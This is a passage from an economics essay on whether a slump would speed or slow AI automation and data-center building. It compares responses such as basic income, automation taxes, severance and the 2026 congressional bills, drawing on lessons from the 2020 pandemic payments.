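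Data centers carry a similar risk because their builders invest now for revenue they expect later. *Updating our AI bubble call*, from the newsletter econjared, reports that the gap between AI's profits and its capital spending and valuations widened between October 2025 and mid-2026. A slump that reduced expected revenue could make lenders and shareholders less willing to cover that gap.

But an unprofitable data center may keep running. Once its owners have paid for the building and chips, they gain by selling computing at any price above the cost of electricity and staff. If a slump left many data centers half empty, competition would push that price down and make it cheaper for other firms to replace workers. So a collapse in construction could speed up the use of AI for several years, until the chips wore out or became obsolete.

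### What happened to routine jobs in earlier recessions

Reorganizing may also cost firms less in a recession. Suppose switching to AI disrupts an office for a month and saves 30 over the period the firm cares about. A busy firm would lose 40 in orders during the disruption, so it waits. In a slump, the disruption may cost only 15 because staff have less to do. Firms short of cash have a further reason to cut payroll, and managers already planning layoffs can choose the jobs that software can do.

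The history of routine work, such as clerical and assembly-line jobs, fits this account. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2020) found that essentially all the loss of routine jobs in the US over about 35 years happened during economic downturns. According to the NBER's summary of an earlier version, those jobs did not come back afterwards, while employment in high-skill and low-skill occupations either did not fall or recovered soon after output did.

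This helps to explain why employment has recovered more slowly since 1990. Siu and Jaimovich report in *Jobless Recoveries* that after three earlier recessions ended, employment began to rise within about four months on average. Graetz and Michaels (2017) cite figures in *Jobless Recoveries* showing that since the 1990s, employment has grown by less than 1 percent on average in the first two years of a recovery. Gaggl and Kaufmann (2012) found that employment began to behave differently over the business cycle around 1990, and they estimate that without this change it would have recovered significantly faster after each of the next three recessions.

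These studies show when routine jobs disappeared, but they provide less evidence on whether technology was the reason. If it was, other rich countries that used the same technology should also have had jobless recoveries. Graetz and Michaels tested this and found that employment in other developed countries did not recover more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones. Something specific to the US, such as how easily employers can dismiss people, may have mattered as much as the technology.

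Job advertisements provide more direct evidence. *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2018) uses data on nearly all job vacancies posted online to compare US metropolitan areas that the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 hit hard with areas that suffered less. Employers in the hard-hit areas raised their skill requirements more, especially for routine office work, and the difference lasted at least until the end of 2015.

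The difference in requirements persisted six years into the recovery, which employers' ability to be choosy when many people need work does not explain well. That could explain higher requirements for a year or two. The areas and firms that raised requirements more also tended to invest more in equipment, which suggests that they had changed how they worked. An earlier version of the study found larger effects in industries that sell mainly to local customers. Firms in these industries could not make up for weak local demand by selling elsewhere, so this supports the idea that lost sales push firms to reorganize.

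The comparison between areas can't show whether the recession increased the total amount of automation in the long run or only brought it forward. Hershbein and Kahn, quoted by the Upjohn Institute, point out that even a change in timing matters because many people lose the value of their skills at once, and that far fewer would need retraining at any one time if the changes were gradual.

The Great Recession also provides a rough test of the Citrini loop. US output fell by about 4 percent. For the loop to sustain itself, firms would have had to automate work worth roughly 10 percent of the wage bill, in addition to ordinary layoffs. Total employment fell by about 6 percent, for all reasons combined, and had returned to its old level by 2014, so firms automated far less in response to weak demand than the loop requires. AI can do more kinds of work than the software of 2008 could, so firms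 might automate more in the next recession, but the response would have to be several times larger to sustain the loop.

There is no comparable test for AI yet, because it has spread while the US economy was growing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 while its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. If that explanation is right, firms can make large cuts without a recession. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also note that business investment contributed more than consumer spending to US growth in the first quarter of 2026, and that the household saving rate fell to 3.6 percent in March. These figures don't show that weak sales caused firms to automate. A low saving rate means households were spending most of their income, although some may have done so because their pay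 had fallen behind.

### When investors' optimism pays for the equipment

Weak wages do not have to stop construction if owners keep financing it. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy in which AI equipment does workers' tasks and shifts income to owners, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer. In the long run, the interest rate is

interest rate = ρ / (1 + θ × owners' wealth)

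where ρ is the rate that owners with no extra desire to save would require, and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. Suppose ρ is 6 percent and θ times wealth is 0.5. The interest rate is then 4 percent, and if wealth doubles, it falls to 3 percent. Richer owners accept a lower return, so they are willing to hold more equipment.

This economy can settle in two positions, one with little capital and no AI and the other with a lot of both, separated by a threshold. An economy that starts below the threshold won't cross it if investors value companies correctly, because the low interest rates that would justify so much equipment arrive only after the equipment exists. It can cross if investors are optimistic and expect an extra return on AI, which raises share prices and leads firms to build faster. Interest rates rise during the boom and fall later.

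The optimism fades as investors see that the extra return isn't there. Suppose they first expect an extra 6 percentage points a year, then 3 points after two years and 2 points after four. Suppose also that the boom lasts only if they expect at least 3 points until firms start to use AI equipment, and less as firms approach the threshold. The boom then fails unless firms start within two years and are more than a third of the way from that starting point to the threshold by the fourth year. If the economy crosses the threshold in time, share prices fall but the equipment stays. If it doesn't, share prices crash, firms replace only some of the equipment that wears out, and the economy returns to where it began.

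In the January 2026 version of Caballero's paper, high valuations were a rational but fragile outcome that lasted only as long as investors' beliefs stayed coordinated. In the July revision, rational investors alone can't start the boom, so it depends on a mistake. In the big push, by contrast, firms could move to the better outcome just by expecting each other to build.

Owners' saving reduces output in Fornaro and Wolf's fixed-rate case. In Caballero's model, interest rates adjust, firms sell everything they produce, and the saving funds investment. The model therefore shows how AI construction could continue while the wage share falls, but not whether it would continue through a slump. Its investors lose their optimism at a speed that doesn't depend on sales, whereas in a real slump, disappointing AI revenue would probably make investors lose it sooner.

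In Caballero's model, wages rise or hold steady during the boom, and if the boom fails, they return only to where they started. This is because firms add ordinary equipment along with AI, which keeps workers productive. That assumption looks doubtful for the current US boom, in which private investment outside AI has declined slightly as a share of GDP. If firms buy servers instead of ordinary equipment, workers lose this protection.

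### Which response is likely to win

The most important condition is who bears the fixed cost. A firm that can cancel its AI subscription at any time risks little by trying it in a slump, whereas a firm that must first rebuild its records and procedures needs to be confident of future sales. These are judgments from the theory and the history of routine jobs, since no study has yet measured them for AI:

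| Situation | Use of existing AI | Building of new capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Short slump, AI bought by use | Probably faster | Somewhat slower |
| Short slump, AI needs costly integration | Could go either way | Somewhat slower |
| Long slump, finance cheap | Probably faster | Could go either way |
| Long slump, finance scarce | Faster at first, then slower | Much slower |

Scarce finance affects the two columns differently because an AI subscription needs no loan. A retailer that can't borrow may even be keener to replace staff, while a company that wants to build a $10 billion data center has to wait. But if the shortage lasts for years, computing becomes more expensive because old chips wear out and aren't replaced, and workers may have accepted lower pay. More expensive computing and lower pay both eventually slow the use of AI. Cheap finance would prevent much of this, but AI companies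 may still not build if they expect few new customers.

Exports matter mainly for AI with a large fixed cost. A German machine maker whose foreign orders hold up can spread the cost of a new system over the same sales as before, even if German households are spending less. A local restaurant chain depends on those households, so it is more likely to choose AI that saves money immediately, such as booking software. If AI reduced demand in most rich countries at once, exporters would lose much of this advantage.

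When AI use speeds up while construction slows, demand falls because workers lose wages and because builders and equipment makers lose orders. The lost orders would reduce US demand fairly little, since most AI equipment comes from abroad, but Taiwan and South Korea, which make much of it, would lose more. A fall in AI investment therefore does not mean that the threat to jobs has passed.

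## Redistribution and automation taxes as responses

A government facing an AI slump would want to restore total spending, stop firms from automating too much and protect the people who lose work, but one policy rarely does all three. Suppose AI displaces 5 percent of the US wage bill, and the government taxes profits to pay out an amount equal to the lost wages, 3 percent of GDP, in equal shares to all adults. Each adult gets about $3,500 a year. Total spending largely recovers, but someone who lost a $60,000 job receives the same payment as someone who is still employed, and firms have as much reason to automate as before.

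### How each policy changes firms' choices

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas rank policies by whether they correct firms' incentive to automate. In their seven-firm example, automating a task saves a firm 0.7 of a wage and reduces the sector's sales by 0.35, of which the firm loses only 0.05. The table applies their formulas to that example.

| Policy | Rate firms choose | Rate best for joint profit | Gap, in points |
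|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Basic income of any size | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Profit tax at any rate below 100% | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Workers receive a fifth of profits | 64.5% | 35% | 29.5 |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% | 26 |
| Displaced workers recover 60% of pay instead of 30% | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

Basic income has no effect on the automation rate because people receive it with or without a job, so each layoff still removes the same amount of spending. A 25 percent profit tax takes a quarter of what a firm saves by automating, but it also absorbs a quarter of what the firm loses in sales, so the most profitable choice stays the same. This assumes firms can deduct the full cost of automation immediately. If they have to spread the deduction over many years, a profit tax discourages some automation along with other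 investment.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas still see value in basic income because it supports demand and living standards, which gives slower policies time to work. They warn against applying their result to every basic income design. They also note that the higher sales from basic income can attract new competitors, which widens the gap.

Retraining helps displaced workers find better-paid jobs, and wage insurance tops up their pay if they have to take lower-paid ones. In the example, either policy narrows the gap by making automation less harmful, though firms also automate slightly more. Wage insurance works sooner, but it may weaken the incentive to retrain.

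Giving workers shares in their employers does little to reduce automation. Workers spend half their income in the sector, and each firm gets only a seventh of that spending, so a firm that gives its workers a dollar of profit recovers about 7 cents in sales. No firm would voluntarily share profits to increase its sales. Even a law that gave workers all the profits would lower the automation rate only from 65 to 61 percent.

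The tax that closes the gap equals the part of the lost sales that each firm ignores:

tax per automated task = l × (1 − 1/N) = 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30

Firms then automate 35 percent of their tasks, and the tax raises 0.105 per task position. If the government keeps that money, firms are worse off than without the tax, even though they now automate at the rate that maximizes their joint profit. Returning 57 percent of the revenue would leave them as well off as before. The remaining 0.045 could go to displaced workers, who would each get about 13 percent of their old wage.

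If displaced workers received all the revenue, they would spend part of it, so each layoff would do less damage and the same formula would give a tax of only 0.21. Requiring firms to pay each replaced worker 0.21 in severance would have the same effect on firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas class severance as a partial remedy because they treat it as a cost to firms when calculating the best automation rate. If it is instead treated as a transfer to workers, mandatory severance is equivalent to an automation tax, and governments already know how to enforce it.

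### Objections to taxing automation

Payroll data since 2022 suggest that firms in AI-exposed occupations have mostly hired fewer young people. A firm that stops recruiting graduates would owe no severance, because severance laws require a layoff. An automation tax requires someone to count automated tasks, and a tax office would struggle to show which jobs the firm would otherwise have offered.

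Taxing AI use is easier but a poor substitute. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks what counts as one robot or one token (the small unit of text that a language model processes). Even with a clear definition, the number of tokens is a poor measure of the effect on jobs. A nurse who checks a drug interaction may use more tokens than a system that replaces a receptionist.

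The rates politicians have proposed are also far too low to correct the incentive. In the seven-firm example, AI costs 0.3 per task, so a 3 percent tax on AI sales adds at most 0.009 and lowers the automation rate from 65 to 64 percent. To reach 0.30 per task, the tax would have to double the price of AI. Taxes of a few percent may still be a sensible way to raise money.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a tax office can demand payroll and purchasing records that rival firms never see, and that an imprecise tax is much better than none. In their example, a tax of 0.15, half the ideal rate, would restore three-quarters of the profit that firms lose by automating too much.

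In the same example, the tax would hurt firms if displaced workers soon found jobs at their old pay, because automation would then not reduce demand. Firms would be right to automate 70 percent of their tasks, but a tax of 0.30 would hold them to 40 percent. They would lose 0.045 per task position, the same amount they lose in the original example without the tax. Choi and Connell (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a larger model of automation in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*. They argue that any fixed policy is "unacceptably fragile" because nobody knows whether AI will mainly replace workers or help them.

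Lost productivity is a stronger objection to an automation tax when AI does better work than people. If an automated task produces 20 percent more output, the tax that maximizes joint profit in the example rises to about 0.59 of the wage. Much of the increase would only stop firms from competing by producing more, and customers would lose the cheaper goods. A government that cares about customers should therefore not aim for the rate that maximizes profits.

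Economists who want to raise revenue without reducing output usually avoid taxing what firms use in production. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, expect the tax burden to shift away from labor, but they want governments to distinguish AI services sold to final users from productive investment. An automation tax falls on production by design, so it makes sense only if the harm from lost demand exceeds the loss of output.

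A milder argument for taxing AI is that the current tax system favors it over labor. The Tax Foundation replies that firms can deduct wages in full but have historically had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. That is a fair point about deductions, but US employers also pay payroll tax on wages and not on AI. Cutting payroll tax would remove the bias without requiring a definition of "robot", though the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

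Firms might also move automated work abroad. If Ireland alone taxed automation, a bank could have software process its Irish loans in another country, or it could lose business to foreign banks that did not pay the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or border charges like those on carbon. Carbon border charges are already complicated, and measuring the automation behind an imported legal opinion would be much harder.

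### What the demand regime implies for redistribution

Redistribution from profits to workers raises output in a wage-led economy, and the extra tax revenue covers part of its cost. In a profit-led economy it reduces output somewhat, which a government may still accept in order to protect people who have lost their jobs.

The relevant demand regime depends on how the government redistributes income. Higher wages raise labor costs and hurt exports, so the estimates for total demand apply. A transfer funded by a tax on profits doesn't raise labor costs, so the estimates for domestic demand are a better guide. For example, Onaran and Galanis estimate that raising Canada's wage share by one point lowers total demand by 0.12 percent of GDP before the multiplier. If firms cut investment as much in response to a profit tax as they do when higher wages reduce their margins, a transfer of 1 percent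 of GDP would instead raise demand by 0.14 percent. The same transfer would raise demand by about 0.43 percent in the US but slightly reduce output in Belgium and Denmark, the two countries where Onaran and Obst found even domestic demand to be profit-led.

Transfers have another advantage over higher wages as a response to AI, because they don't increase what a firm saves by replacing a worker. In the seven-firm example, a 10 percent wage increase raises that saving enough to push the automation rate from 65 to about 75 percent. Stockhammer and Onaran favor stronger unions, citing a study of 71 countries from 1970 to 2007 in which technology was not the main reason for falling wage shares. That finding was a good reason to strengthen unions in those decades, but it is a weaker one if firms can now respond to pay claims by automating the jobs.

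Small open economies gain from coordinating transfers, as they do from coordinating wages. If households in a small country spend 40 cents of each extra dollar on imports, much of the benefit of a transfer goes to its neighbors. If the neighbors pay similar transfers, their households spend some of the money on the small country's exports. Onaran and Obst report that in 2013 the average EU member sent 62 percent of its exports to other members, so a joint European program would keep most of that spending within the union.

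Coordination is harder when one country loses the wages and another earns the profits. Germany could at least tax the AI services that its insurers buy from American companies. But if an American bank replaces a call center in Manila with American software, the Philippines may have nothing to tax, because the buyer, the seller and the profits are all in the US. Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, names Kenya, India and Nigeria as other countries with many workers in outsourced services. A US basic income would not reach workers in any of these countries, and American unemployment figures would not include their losses.

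### What the pandemic payments showed

The pandemic payments of 2020 are the best recent evidence on how fast a government can replace lost income. The US declared a national emergency on March 13, and President Trump signed the CARES Act two weeks later, after the Senate passed it 96 to 0. It gave most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. The first direct deposits arrived in mid-April. Britain announced on March 20 that it would pay 80 percent of the wages of workers whose employers kept them on without work, and employers could claim the money a month later.

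The payments supported spending, but Americans surveyed by Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber said they had spent or planned to spend only about 40 percent of their checks. Many shops and restaurants were closed, and most recipients still had jobs, so the share might be higher in an AI slump.

Unemployment benefits had a clearer effect, though it depended heavily on when the money arrived. Research with the JPMorgan Chase Institute, using bank records, found that unemployed people who received the enlarged benefits spent more than they had before losing their jobs, while those still waiting for benefits cut their spending by about a fifth.

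Delays were common because many states ran their unemployment systems on decades-old software. Many states also could not quickly calculate a percentage of each person's former pay, so Congress chose a flat $600, and a large share of recipients got more than they had earned at work. A government that wanted to replace, say, 75 percent of displaced workers' wages would need to build the system before the layoffs began.

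Political agreement did not last either. The $600 supplement expired at the end of July 2020, when unemployment was still around 10 percent, and Congress did not pass a replacement until late December. Inflation rose sharply in 2021. Economists disagree about how much the transfers contributed, but the experience has made large payments harder to defend, especially while inflation is above target.

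### Proposals in 2026

In July 2026, Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab published an open letter, "We Must Act Now." ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. The letter warns of possible large-scale job displacement and calls for institutions that steer AI "in a direction that complements humans." It is evidence of wide concern among economists, but because it is only four sentences long, it gives little indication of which policy they would choose.

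Members of Congress have been more specific. These bills would raise the most money from AI companies:

| Bill and sponsor | Source of money | Main uses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, Sen. Bernie Sanders | One-time 50 percent tax on large AI companies, paid in shares | Dividends to the public, later public services | Introduced June 18; no co-sponsors by late September |
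| AI Tax and Work Protection Act, Rep. Greg Casar | Tax on large AI companies' tokens or revenue | Public jobs program | Introduced August 6 and sent to committee |
| AI Horizon Fund bill, Sen. Mark Kelly | Taxes on AI use, digital advertising and AI firms' excess profits | Higher unemployment benefits and job programs | Introduced September 24; no co-sponsors the next day |

Casar's bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044; U.S. Congress, 2026), has the most useful design for a sudden slump because Congress would not have to agree on a new tax during the crisis. The tax starts at 2 percent of the value of tokens or 3 percent of AI revenue, whichever raises more, and the rates increase when unemployment goes above 5 percent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The revenue would pay for work such as building housing and caring for children and the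 elderly (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*). However, the rates could fail to rise if displaced people stopped looking for work, because the unemployment rate would then leave them out.

Kelly's bill does the most for people who have just lost their jobs. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes benefits of at least 75 percent of former wages for 26 weeks. If AI displaced 5 percent of the wage bill and nobody found other work in the first year, these benefits would add about 1.1 percent of GDP to workers' incomes. They would restore a little over half of the lost consumption, while benefits at half of former wages would restore a third. The fund would start with $30 billion, or about 0.1 percent of GDP, so it would depend heavily on its new taxes. Kelly's office had given no estimate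 of how much those taxes would raise.

Sanders's bill would move far more wealth, but it might do little for demand at first. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, puts the annual dividend at 5 percent, or more than $1,000 a person and about $350 billion in total. If people spent 58 cents of each dollar, as Onaran and Galanis estimate for US wages, consumption would rise by about $200 billion. But current shareholders would lose $7 trillion. If they cut their spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar of share wealth lost, as Bigot and Espic's calculation assumes, consumption would fall by up to $190 billion, though the cut would be smaller in the US to the extent that foreigners own the shares. Like a basic income, the dividend would leave other firms' incentive to automate unchanged. Its main advantage is that payments would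 grow if AI companies came to earn a large part of national income.

Other bills are more modest and have bipartisan support. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* reviews six that would mainly improve data collection or support training, and questions whether pilot programs and tax credits could expand quickly enough. One proposal Osmonbekov describes would refund employers 30 percent of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 per worker each year. That could help accounts clerks learn to use AI, but it would do little for those whose employers no longer needed them.

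European governments are mostly still discussing principles. In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said that basic income deserves serious consideration, and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested that it could cushion the disruption (Mureithi 2026, in *AI, the Future of Work*), but neither has put forward a bill.

### Would governments act in time?

A severe slump would probably bring some government response, because politicians have strong reasons to send people money once millions have lost their jobs, and the US and most European countries can borrow it. Taxes on AI are also popular. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 percent of voters in closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies, though the poll came from a campaign group. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent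 tax on AI revenue.

Governments responded to the pandemic faster than they usually respond to recessions, because its start was obvious, few people blamed the unemployed, and people expected it to end. The response to the recession that began in December 2007 was more typical. Congress passed tax rebates early in 2008, but the main spending package didn't become law until February 2009, fourteen months after the recession started. If AI displaced workers all at once, the first year would be the worst, and help that took fourteen months would arrive after it was over.

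AI job losses would also be easier to dispute. Economists still can't say how much of the recent weakness in young people's employment is due to AI. If GDP kept growing while wages fell behind, there might be no recession to respond to. If automation raised prices at first, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model, opponents could argue that new transfers would make inflation worse.

Permanent redistribution would need far more tax revenue than the federal government now collects from companies. Bloomberg Government reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects $404 billion from corporate taxes in 2026 and $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes. Raising another 3 percent of GDP from profits would more than triple corporate tax revenue. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profits and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax on AI sales would collect money from them sooner, which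 is one of Casar's arguments for it. But most of the savings from replacing workers may go to the companies that use AI, which have more money and better lobbyists than the workers they lay off.

The three bills in the table had attracted little support by the autumn. Any that do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Temporary payments financed by borrowing are therefore likely in a sharp slump, probably after some delay. An automation tax large enough to change firms' decisions is unlikely to be in place before such a slump, and a slow fall in the wage share might lead to neither the payments nor the tax.
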